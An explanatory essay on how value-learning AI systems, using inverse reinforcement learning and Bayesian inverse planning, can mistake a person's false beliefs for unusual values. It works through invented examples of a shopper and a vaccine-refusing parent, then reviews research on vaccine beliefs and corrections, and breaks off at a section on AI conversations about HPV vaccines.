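# How AI systems can tell a person's mistaken beliefs from unusual values

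## How does an observer infer what a person values from what they do?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that aims to build systems that infer what people care about, mostly from what they do. The observer is whoever or whatever makes the inference, which in this field is usually software. A value is how much an outcome matters to a person, and a belief is the probability the person gives to some state of the world or consequence of an action. Behaviour depends on both. A parent who refuses a vaccine may care little about the child's health, or may care a great deal and have a false belief about the vaccine. A false belief is one that departs substantially from the facts or the best available evidence.

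In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a badly stated one may do serious harm. A program that recommends medical treatments, for instance, cannot start with a precise objective, because nobody knows in advance what this patient, these relatives and this doctor prefer. Russell therefore proposes that machines start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. In a post on the pitfalls of this approach, Steinhardt and Evans mention website logs, videos and history books as plentiful records of behaviour. They expect these records to be hard to use, since software must first recognise, for example, which action a person in a video is taking.

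Companies that build language models already use a narrow version of the idea. They train on demonstrations (example answers for the model to imitate) and comparisons (a judge's choice of the better of two answers). The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this as inferring a reward from human data. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) recovered an explicit reward from demonstrations alone, using eight features of an answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness and length. But other language models wrote those demonstrations, so despite the title, the reward describes what the models tend to produce and is at best indirect evidence about people.

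### Ben and the can of anchovies

Many different values are consistent with any given behaviour, a problem that the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls underdetermination in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). The paper gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna.

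Expected utility is the standard way to write down how beliefs and values combine. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(s, a), added up over all states s,

where p(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, and U(s, a) is a number for how much they value the result of doing a in that state. The idea is old. Russell traces it from Antoine Arnauld in 1662 through Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with an inner quantity he called utility, to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944.

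Suppose Ben values tuna at +1, anchovies at −1 and going home with nothing at 0. If he is 90% sure that the can holds tuna, taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so he takes it. A shopper with the opposite tastes who is 90% sure that the can holds anchovies also has an expected utility of 0.8, so she takes it too. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell which of the two combinations of beliefs and values led to it.

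### Two kinds of decision process

Most behaviour is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers usually describe such a sequence as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the effects of the actions, and a function that gives the person's reward. A third function describes the person's behaviour.

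- The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- The reward function, R(s), is a number for how much the person values being in state s. Some authors let it depend on the action too.
- The policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the person takes action a in state s.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transition function gives the ball's likely landing places, with more spread for difficult shots, and each stroke loses the player one point. A good player looks for the policy with the best expected total over the whole game, so an action's expected utility has to include everything likely to follow from it.

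In an MDP the player always sees where the ball is. If thick fog hides the ball, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The player then has only a belief p(s) about where the ball might be, and the best action depends on that belief. The player revises the belief with each observation o by Bayes' rule, p(s | o) ∝ p(o | s) × p(s), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

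Steinhardt and Evans think the MDP is good enough for narrow tasks, such as picking a favourite photo from a display. It isn't good enough for most real tasks, because people have limited information and that information changes as they go. People can also be wrong about what their actions do (the transition function), and a model of them then needs further components.

### Running the planning backwards

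Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their observed behaviour, given an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. This reverses planning, which derives actions from values and beliefs. Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), he asked for the reward function a person is optimising, given measurements of their behaviour over time, measurements of their sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

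Measurements of a person's senses matter here because they bear on what the person could have known. Researchers don't need these measurements if they state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), because in an MDP the person sees everything relevant. They need only the person's policy and the transition function.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there is usually a large set of them. (A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case. It makes any behaviour at all optimal.) They proposed rules of thumb for picking one, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir preferred to keep all the candidates and give each a probability:

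P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

P(R), the prior, is how plausible the reward function R seemed before the observer watched the person. P(actions | R), the likelihood, is how probable the person's actions would be if they had that reward function. To use the formula, the observer takes a candidate R, solves the planning problem to find how well each available action serves those values, uses the result to calculate the likelihood of the actions the person took, and multiplies by the prior. Repeating this for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Ramachandran and Amir sample reward functions instead of trying them all. In one of their illustrations, a single action can lead to three different states, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of these states would explain why the person keeps choosing that action, so the observer should spread the probability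 among the three explanations.

Ramachandran and Amir argue that inferring the reward function is more useful than copying the policy, because a copied policy is of little use once the environment changes, while an observer who knows the reward function can work out a new one.

Cognitive scientists arrived at nearly the same method while studying how people understand one another. Baker and colleagues call theirs Bayesian inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule to work backwards through a model of planning, from an action to the beliefs and values that probably produced it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they assume that people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Their general framework includes beliefs as a separate component that depends on what the person can perceive. But in the simpler model they tested, the person had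 a full view of the surroundings, so the person's beliefs always matched the facts.

### The Boltzmann rule

The likelihood needs one more ingredient, which is how reliably people choose the best action. If the observer assumed perfect choice, a single slip would rule out the person's true values for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

A person is exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility, and the number α sets how strongly expected utility affects the choice. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. If the expected utilities of two options differ by one unit, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at α = 0, 73% at α = 1 and 98% at α = 4. A person who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational and makes small mistakes often but large ones rarely.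 Ramachandran and Amir interpret α as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

The choice of α affects which explanations remain plausible. Baker and colleagues point out that a high α fits a direct path to a goal very well and a wandering path very badly, while a low α fits most paths moderately and none closely. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. In their simplest model, where she has one fixed goal and knows everything relevant, the only available explanation is that her actions tend to be noisy. Baker and colleagues had to add other possibilities to the model before it could explain her behavior as a change of mind or an errand she had to do first.

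### Why a false belief is not noise

Models that use the Boltzmann rule normally assume that the person knows the facts and that every departure from the best action is random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that human departures are more systematic, because they come from persistent false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as giving in to temptation. Random errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but a false belief biases the person's choices in the same direction for as long as they hold it.

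An example with invented numbers for Ben shows the difference. Before he enters the shop, an observer thinks there is a 95% chance that he prefers tuna and a 5% chance that he prefers anchovies. The observer also allows a 10% chance that he has the two labels mixed up and will stay mixed up. Ben is sure of whatever he believes. The fish he wants is worth +1 to him, the other fish −1 and no can 0, and α is 4. Ben takes the anchovies on this visit and again on the next.

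| What the observer assumes | Explanation | Before | After one can | After two cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben knows what is in the can | He wants anchovies | 5% | 74% | 99% |
| Ben knows what is in the can | He wants tuna and slipped | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| Ben may be mistaken | He wants anchovies and knows what they are | 4.5% | 29% | 32% |
| Ben may be mistaken | He wants tuna and thinks this is tuna | 9.5% | 61% | 68% |
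| Ben may be mistaken | He wants tuna, knows this is not tuna, and slipped | 85.5% | 10% | 0.2% |

(The remaining case, in which Ben wants anchovies, thinks the can is tuna and takes it by a slip, never reaches 1%.)

After two cans, the observer who assumes that Ben knows the facts has discarded good information about his tastes. The observer who allows for a mistake has also rightly rejected the slip as an explanation, but still thinks Ben probably wants tuna. De Font-Reaulx makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that prior information that Ben hates anchovies is evidence that he chose by mistake. The result depends heavily on the prior probability of a mix-up, though. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the odds become about five to one in favour of Ben wanting anchovies, and further purchases won't change them, because both explanations predict the purchases equally well.

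Steinhardt and Evans describe cases like Ben's. In one, a person walks to a café that has already closed. An observer that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk, and miss that they wanted a drink. In another, a person takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may falsely believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects.

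A model can predict a person's actions accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that in simulated decision problems, the inferred rewards were much worse when the observer used the Boltzmann rule by default for people whose errors were systematic.

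### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability.

In the classic test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and Anne moves it while she is away. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is where she left it, since she doesn't know it was moved. Wimmer and Perner published the founding study in 1983 and found that four-year-olds could take the other person's perspective. According to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, children begin to understand false beliefs at about three or four, and the ability becomes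 fully stable only at five or six. The age depends partly on the method. In a version that recorded where children looked in anticipation instead of relying on a spoken answer, 25-month-olds already expected the actor to act on the false belief.

A child who expects Sally to look in the object's new place assumes that her beliefs match the facts, an assumption also built into an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The child has an easier task than an observer doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because the child knows what Sally wants and only has to predict where she will go. The observer sees her go to the empty hiding place and has to infer what she wants. If it assumes she knows where the object is, it will conclude that she wants something else.

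## Why can refusing a vaccine look like not caring about health?

People often judge parents' values by whether they vaccinate. *Community Barriers, Enablers, and Normative Embedding of Second Year of Life Vaccination* (Wolff, Aborigo and colleagues, 2023) reports on 26 discussion groups with parents in Ghana. Participants said that people call caregivers who refuse vaccination "wicked" or "lazy", and one woman expected others to conclude that such a mother doesn't care about her child's health. Some parents who refuse vaccines judge those who accept them in a similar way. In *‘Get your own house in order’*, non-vaccinating parents broadly agreed that they take better care of their children than vaccinating parents, who in their view put little thought into their children's health. Yet *A qualitative systematic review of factors influencing parents’ vaccination decision-making* found that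 many British parents, whatever they had decided, saw their choice as part of being a good parent.

An observer can make this mistake even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The example below shows how, using invented numbers.

### The parent's decision

The parent's choice depends on five quantities:

- w is the weight on the child's health, meaning how bad it would be for the parent if the child became seriously ill or the vaccine seriously harmed the child.
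- d is the risk of serious illness without the vaccine, as the parent believes it to be.
- q is the believed risk of serious illness with the vaccine.
- h is the believed risk of serious harm from the vaccine.
- c is the trouble of going to the clinic.

A parent who refuses expects to lose w × d. A parent who vaccinates expects to lose w × q + w × h + c. The gain from vaccinating is the difference:

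gain = w(d − q − h) − c

Let d = 0.010, q = 0.001 and c = 1. A caring parent has w = 1,000, so they consider a serious illness in their child as bad as the trouble of 1,000 clinic visits. An indifferent parent has w = 10. The true risk of serious harm from the vaccine is 1 in 100,000 (0.00001), but some parents believe it is 1 in 20 (0.05). Parents choose by the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, which for two options gives P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(gain)).

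| Parent | Belief about vaccine harm | Gain from vaccinating | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | True | 1,000 × 0.00899 − 1 = 7.99 | 0.0003 |
| Caring | False | 1,000 × (−0.041) − 1 = −42 | almost 1 |
| Indifferent | True | 10 × 0.00899 − 1 = −0.91 | 0.71 |
| Indifferent | False | 10 × (−0.041) − 1 = −1.41 | 0.80 |

Among parents who falsely believe a vaccine is harmful, those who care about their child's health are more likely to refuse it than those who are indifferent, because the harm they expect matters more to them.

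Models of vaccination use formulas of the same general form. In those that *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* reviews, a person vaccinates when the expected private benefit, plus any benefit they see in protecting others, exceeds the perceived drawbacks. (The example leaves out protecting others.) *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) models two vaccine scares in England and Wales, one over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s and one over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in the 1990s. It keeps the penalty of infection fixed and lets the perceived penalty of vaccinating rise and fall. The model, in which parents also copy one another and respond to outbreaks, fits the fall and recovery in vaccination fairly well. A change in beliefs alone could therefore have produced the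 pattern, but the fit doesn't show that parents' concern for health stayed the same, because the model uses only the ratio of the two penalties.

### An observer who assumes the parent knows the facts

Observer A starts out 95% confident that the parent cares about the child's health. It assumes that every parent knows the true risks, so it uses only the two rows of the table with true beliefs. The parent refuses, and A multiplies each prior by the probability of refusing:

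- The parent cares: 0.95 × 0.00034 = 0.00032
- The parent is indifferent: 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036

The probability that the parent cares is now 0.00032 / (0.00032 + 0.036), or about 1%. A single refusal has reversed A's conclusion. The arithmetic is correct, and the error comes entirely from the assumption about the parent's beliefs. An observer makes the same mistake in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the closed café.

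The size of the error also depends on the other numbers. With α = 0.5, which makes slips more common, A would still assign a 36% probability that the parent cares. If the disease were rarer, with d = 0.002 and q = 0.0002, a caring parent with true beliefs would gain only 0.79 from vaccinating and would refuse 31% of the time. A would then remain 89% confident that the parent cares. The observer also needs to know c, the burden of the trip. If c were 10 instead of 1, a caring, well-informed parent would stay at home 73% of the time. The trip can be a real burden. Parents told Wolff and colleagues of long walks with heavy toddlers, and of clinics that sent them home because the vaccine had run out.

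### An observer who allows for a false belief

Observer B gives the false belief a 10% prior and assumes it is equally common among caring and indifferent parents. B therefore compares four explanations. It multiplies the prior for each one by the probability of refusing under that explanation, then divides by the total, 0.1314, so that the results add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Prior | Prior × probability of refusing | After the refusal |
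|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, true belief | 85.5% | 0.0003 | 0.2% |
| Caring, false belief | 9.5% | 0.0950 | 72.3% |
| Indifferent, true belief | 4.5% | 0.0321 | 24.4% |
| Indifferent, false belief | 0.5% | 0.0040 | 3.1% |

B now thinks there is about a 73% chance that the parent cares, down from 95%, and a 75% chance that they hold the false belief. The refusal has changed B's view of the parent's beliefs far more than B's confidence that they care. B now thinks the explanation it favoured at the start, a caring parent who knows the facts, is very unlikely.

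Suppose both observers then learn that the parent goes to great trouble to protect the child in some other way. Assume a caring parent would do this with probability 0.9 and an indifferent one with probability 0.1, whatever they believe about vaccines. This evidence multiplies each observer's odds that the parent cares by nine. B's odds rise from about 2.6:1 to about 24:1, a probability of 96%. A's odds started so low that A's probability reaches only about 8%.

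Inverse planning treats effort as evidence of what a person values. If someone takes a difficult route, this suggests that the goal was worth the effort to them (*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, 2026). In the paper's experiments, people also drew different conclusions about what someone wants and how burdensome an action is depending on how close the two people in a scenario were, so an observer can't give effort the same weight in every relationship.

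Some parents who refuse vaccines put a lot of effort into their children's health. For *Understanding the perceived logic of care by vaccine-hesitant and vaccine-refusing parents*, Ward, Attwell and colleagues (2017) interviewed 29 Australian parents who had refused or delayed vaccines or accepted only some. Parents described growing vegetables, cooking from scratch, filtering water and keeping chemicals out of the house to keep their children healthy. One mother breastfed her son for 28 months to build up his immunity.

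These interviews also suggest that B's sum is too simple in two ways. First, the parents were mostly middle-class and could afford organic food and private schools. A poorer parent might care just as much but be unable to pay for such things, so the absence of visible effort would be weak evidence of indifference. Second, many of the parents believed that their efforts made vaccines less necessary, which in the example means they had a lower d. Their effort was therefore evidence about their beliefs as well as their values, but B treats it as evidence about values alone.

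### How much depends on the prior

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability of a false belief, as it did with Ben's can of anchovies. The next table repeats B's calculation with priors other than 10%.

| Prior for the false belief | Parent cares, after the refusal | Parent cares, after the refusal and the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Observer A) | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 24% |
| 1% | 22% | 71% |
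| 5% | 57% | 92% |
| 10% | 73% | 96% |
| 25% | 87% | 98% |

If B sees only the refusal, it infers that the parent probably cares when its prior for the false belief is above about 3.7%. If B also sees the effort, a prior of about 0.4% is enough. So an observer that allows for a false belief but treats it as very rare does little better than A until it sees evidence beyond the refusal.

The prior that matters here is the share of caring parents who hold the false belief. Indifferent parents refuse 71% of the time with the true belief and 80% with the false one, so it hardly matters how many of them are mistaken. Caring parents almost always refuse if they hold the false belief, but otherwise refuse only rarely, by mistake.

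A prior can also go out of date. In the two scares that Bauch and Bhattacharyya studied, media reports of alleged risks began in 1974 for the whooping cough vaccine and in 1998 for MMR, and vaccination rates kept falling for four or five years. An observer still using a pre-scare estimate of how common fear of the vaccine was would have been much too quick to blame later refusals on indifference.

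### What Observer A does next

AI systems usually learn someone's values in order to act on them, so A's error affects later advice. Suppose the child develops a fever some months later. A visit to the clinic would lower the risk of a serious complication by 0.005, and the trouble of going is again 1.

After the refusal, A's average estimate of w is 0.009 × 1,000 + 0.991 × 10, or about 19. It values the visit at 19 × 0.005, or about 0.09, which is less than the trouble of going, so it advises the parent to stay at home. B's average estimate is about 728, so it values the visit at about 3.6 and advises the parent to go. If A had also seen the parent's other efforts to protect the child, its estimate would still be only about 84, too low to change its advice.

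A assumes the parent already knows the vaccine's safety record, so it also has no reason to mention it. A would even agree with the refusal, because for a parent with w = 19, vaccinating has a gain of 19 × 0.00899 − 1 = −0.83. B puts w at about 728, and the same calculation with the true risks gives a gain of about 5.5, so B can conclude that the refusal works against what the parent probably wants.

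### Miriam and the flu shot

The observer in the example so far knows that parents value a vaccine only for its effects on health. An observer that doesn't know this can misread people who accept vaccines as well as people who refuse them. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Being vaccinated has instrumental value for her, meaning that she values it only as a way to get something else she values, in this case avoiding the flu. Something has intrinsic value for a person if they value it for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx borrows an example from David Hume: a man exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain.

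An instrumental value can be calculated from a person's other values and their beliefs. De Font-Reaulx proposes this formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), added up over all the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

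The symbol ¬ means "not". The first bracket is what the person expects if o happens, and the second is what they expect if it doesn't. All the probabilities are the person's own, so a false belief goes into the formula in the same way as a true one.

De Font-Reaulx gives no numbers for Miriam, so suppose that she values having the flu at −100, not having it at 0, and being vaccinated at 0 for its own sake. She thinks her chance of catching the flu is 10% without the shot and 4% with it. Being vaccinated is then worth (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = 6 to her. The result changes with what she believes:

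| What Miriam believes | Flu risk without the shot | Flu risk with the shot | Value of being vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shot gives ordinary protection | 10% | 4% | +6 |
| She catches the flu very easily | 50% | 20% | +30 |
| She is already immune | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The shot does nothing | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| The shot causes flu | 10% | 15% | −5 |

Miriam dislikes the flu equally in every row. Only her beliefs differ, and depending on them, she values being vaccinated a lot, doesn't value it at all, or prefers to avoid it.

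The formula for the parent's decision is an example of the same calculation. Being vaccinated affects two outcomes, serious illness and serious harm from the vaccine, and the parent values each at −w. The two impacts add up to w(d − q) − wh, the parent's gain before subtracting the trouble of the trip. The child's being vaccinated is worth about +9 to a caring parent who knows the facts and −41 to an equally caring parent with the false belief.

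De Font-Reaulx adds a refinement that matters for real data, because ordinary conditional probabilities can mix up causes and signs. If doctors mostly give flu shots to frail people, learning that someone has had one may suggest that they are at higher risk of flu, even though the shot lowers the risk. The full version of the formula therefore uses what the person believes would happen if someone intervened to make o true without changing whatever normally causes o.

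This structure lets an observer work out values that it has never seen a person act on. From Miriam's flu shot, the observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu. It could then predict her interest in a new flu treatment. De Font-Reaulx says people make such inferences all the time, and is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone values.

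### When the observer puts the reward on the vaccine

An observer doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might see Miriam get her shot and assign a positive reward to the state "vaccinated". De Font-Reaulx objects that this misrepresents her psychology and gives the observer no way to conclude that she wants to avoid the flu. The observer would also wrongly expect her to want the shot even if she learned that she was immune, and would see no reason for her to want any other protection against flu.

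The same observer would give "vaccinated" a negative reward after seeing a parent refuse. Its mistake would differ from Observer A's, because it would conclude that the parent dislikes vaccination in itself and draw no conclusion about whether the parent values the child's health. It would therefore expect the parent to keep refusing even after learning that the vaccine is safe. That would be right for some people, such as those who hate needles and so give the injection a negative intrinsic value, which r(o) can represent. But the observer would explain every refusal this way.

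Such an observer can predict behaviour well for a long time. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on the first 99 days. Similarly, if someone gets a flu shot every autumn, an observer that thinks she likes flu shots has little reason to doubt it.

The mistake becomes visible when circumstances change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an experiment that trained several methods on a maze and then blocked the old path. The paper reports that the methods whose rewards depended on both position and action had learned to reward the old path. Only one method, whose reward depended on position alone, consistently reached the goal in the new maze. The parallel with vaccines is rough, since "vaccinated"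 is a state and not an action. An observer who rewards states instead of actions can still choose the wrong state.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people choose, behaviour in one environment leaves the reward too uncertain to guarantee good decisions once the transition function (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome) changes. Correcting a person's false belief changes the transition function they plan with, so a reward that predicted their refusals may predict their later choices badly.

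An IRL observer can also explain Miriam's choice without rewarding the vaccine itself. If its states include having the flu, and its transition function includes how far the shot lowers the risk, it can assign a negative reward to the flu and explain the shot as a plan to avoid it. De Font-Reaulx accepts that methods which model the consequences of actions have the basic tools for this. Using the real transition function works for Miriam because her beliefs are roughly right, but it gives the wrong answer for a parent who believes that the vaccine harms 1 child in 20. Given the real risks, refusing mostly exposes the child to illness, so the observer concludes, as Observer A did, that the child's illness matters little to the parent.

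## Do people who refuse vaccines do so because of false beliefs?

False beliefs cause some vaccine refusals, but far from all. In surveys, people who doubt vaccines tend to hold many related beliefs, several of them false. But a survey can't show that the beliefs came first, because someone who has decided against a vaccine for another reason may pick up beliefs that justify the decision. Experiments in which researchers correct a belief and then check whether people get vaccinated are better evidence of whether the belief caused the refusal.

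### Fourteen linked beliefs

Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018), in *Articulating lay theories through graphical models*, mapped the beliefs that surround childhood vaccination in the United States. They drew on earlier research, anti-vaccine websites and their own surveys of sceptics to list 13 beliefs that might affect whether people intend to vaccinate their children. The intention itself was the fourteenth item. They sorted all 14 by how abstract they were:

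| Level | What the scales measured |
|---|---|
| Worldviews | Preferring natural things to artificial ones; seeing health as a matter of balance |
| General theories | Being a protective parent; thinking that parents know more about their children's health than experts do; scepticism about medicine |
| Specific claims | How dangerous vaccines are, whether they contain toxic additives and how well they work; how rare and how severe childhood diseases are; whether a baby's immune system is weak, has a limited capacity, and is strained by vaccines |
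| Intention | Intending to vaccinate one's children |

Each scale had four to six statements, at least one of them worded in the opposite direction. People rated each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and their score on each scale was the average. Powell and colleagues revised the scales until people answered the statements within each one consistently. They then surveyed 1,200 American adults online and kept the 1,130 who passed an attention check.

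Two of the scales measure preference for natural things and protectiveness towards one's children, which are closer to values than beliefs. The resulting network therefore mixes beliefs and values.

### Learning the network from the answers

A Bayesian network draws each belief as a point, with an arrow from one belief to another that it influences. In the version that Powell and colleagues used, a person's score on belief i depends on the beliefs with arrows pointing to it:

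score(i) = constant + Σ w(i, j) × score(j) + random error, added up over every belief j with an arrow to i

The weight w(i, j) measures how strongly belief j affects belief i. An algorithm found the arrows in two stages. It first kept the pairs of beliefs that were very probably still related after accounting for the other beliefs, then searched for the set of arrows among those pairs that best fitted the answers. Powell and colleagues added the rule that a more concrete belief could never influence a more abstract one.

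They built the network from 904 people's answers and tested it on the other 226, predicting each score from the person's other 13. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.83 with the real scores. They were good for beliefs about vaccine danger but much weaker for parental protectiveness. People's views on vaccines and their intention to use them therefore seem to be poor predictors of how protective they consider themselves as parents. This is some evidence against attributing refusal to a lack of care, but it is weak because few people would describe themselves as unprotective.

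Three beliefs were directly linked to parents' intention to vaccinate: how well vaccines work, how dangerous they are, and how severe the diseases are. Powell and colleagues had also hoped that teaching parents that a baby's immune system is not easily overwhelmed would make them more willing to vaccinate. But the belief that the immune system has a limited capacity had a correlation of only −0.10 with intention. This may be because people who hold that belief tend to think that vaccines strain the immune system, which lowers intention, but also that childhood diseases are more severe, which raises it.

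In this kind of network, the effect along one route is the product of the weights on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all routes. With invented weights, the first route might contribute 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125 and the second 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so they nearly cancel. Correcting this false belief might then change nobody's decision.

Powell and colleagues suggest telling parents how dangerous measles is and how vaccines protect against it. They cite an earlier experiment in which reassurance about vaccine safety failed to change attitudes, while information about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella improved them.

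The three researchers published a larger version of the work in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in 2023, with five surveys and 3,196 participants in total. According to Weisman and Gibson's *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines*, the later model predicted people's beliefs well and explained how people revised them after educational messages and outside events. It also led to a new message that improved attitudes to vaccines.

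### COVID vaccines for children

Weisman and Gibson used the same method with 1,524 American parents in December 2024. They measured 12 beliefs and asked whether each parent would advise a friend to vaccinate a child against COVID. The answers to this question correlated at 0.61 with whether the parents' own children had ever had a COVID vaccine, so they are some evidence of behaviour.

Endorsing the vaccine correlated most strongly with the beliefs that it works and that it benefits the community (0.85 each), followed by the belief that it is dangerous for children (−0.81). Endorsement correlated less strongly with the belief that COVID is a serious disease for children (0.51).

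They then simulated educational programmes by shifting one belief at a time by a fixed amount in favour of vaccination and using the network to calculate how far endorsement would rise. Beliefs about the vaccine's benefits to the child and the community were the most promising targets, while beliefs about the severity and long-term risks of COVID had little effect. For measles, the 2023 work had found that beliefs about the disease's severity and the vaccine's danger both mattered a lot, so a parent may refuse two vaccines for different reasons. The simulation shifted every belief equally far, but the failed reassurances about vaccine safety suggest that some beliefs are much harder to shift than others.

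Some beliefs associated with refusing a COVID vaccine are roughly true. Weisman and Gibson say that only a small number of children become severely ill with COVID, and they recommend telling parents plainly that vaccinated people can still catch it. A parent who declines the vaccine because the child is at low risk may be weighing the facts differently from a doctor without being wrong about them.

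### Why the arrows don't prove causes

In both networks, the researchers assumed that specific claims about vaccines influence people's intentions and never the other way round. Powell and colleagues found that their rule about abstract and concrete beliefs hardly changed how well the model fitted, so the answers were compatible with the assumed order but don't confirm it. The answers also didn't settle the direction of three arrows in the first network and six in the second, so the researchers had to choose those directions arbitrarily. Weisman and Gibson say that causal conclusions would need further work.

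A general feeling for or against a vaccine could also influence a parent's answer to every question about it. Beliefs would then predict refusal very well without causing it. *Belief correlations with parental vaccine hesitancy*, by Matthews, Nowak and colleagues, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In its nationally representative survey, parents' beliefs predicted vaccine-hesitant behaviour better than demographics, social networks or scientific reasoning did, and this held even for beliefs with no vaccine or health content. A belief unrelated to health is unlikely to be a parent's reason for refusing, and more likely reflects a wider outlook that also affects how the parent sees vaccines.

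### Correcting a belief and following what people do

The clearest evidence that a false belief can cause refusal comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors in February 2021 and found that 89% trusted the approved COVID vaccines and 90% wanted to be vaccinated or already were. A sample of 2,101 adults from the public guessed, on average, that these figures were 61% and 57%, and about nine in ten guessed too low.

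In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of this sample three charts of the doctors' answers. They then asked everyone about their vaccination status in 11 further surveys up to the end of November.

| Outcome | Difference between people who saw the charts and people who didn't |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of doctors who trust the vaccines, after two weeks | 5 points higher |
| Estimated share of doctors who want the vaccine, after two weeks | 6 points higher |
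| Intending to get vaccinated | About 3 points higher |
| Vaccinated, July to November | 3.5 to 4.4 points higher |

The last figure depends on which chance differences between the two groups the researchers adjust for. They checked people's answers against another agency's survey and official vaccination certificates, and found almost no false reports.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the charts or not, so the charts caused the extra vaccinations. The effect appeared mainly among people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccine and people who had not planned to get vaccinated, although Bartoš and colleagues call these comparisons tentative. So some people who would otherwise have refused the vaccine accepted it once their false belief about doctors was corrected.

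The charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13–16%, so most people who would have stayed unvaccinated without them still did. Correcting the belief completely might have had a larger effect, since the charts closed only 5 or 6 points of a roughly 30-point gap. But about 90% of the sample had started with the false belief, and 77% had been vaccinated by the end of November, so most people who held the belief must have got vaccinated anyway.

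Other corrections have changed beliefs without changing plans. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2015 that a correction made Americans less likely to believe that the flu vaccine can give you flu. It did not make them more willing to have the vaccine, and people who were already very worried about side effects became less willing. The myth was probably not their reason for avoiding the vaccine, or at least not their only one. When someone refuses a vaccine and holds a false belief about it, an observer still has to ask whether that person would decide differently without the belief.

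### Conversations with AI systems

Several recent trials tested whether talking with a language model makes people more willing to vaccinate. Three of them were about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers.

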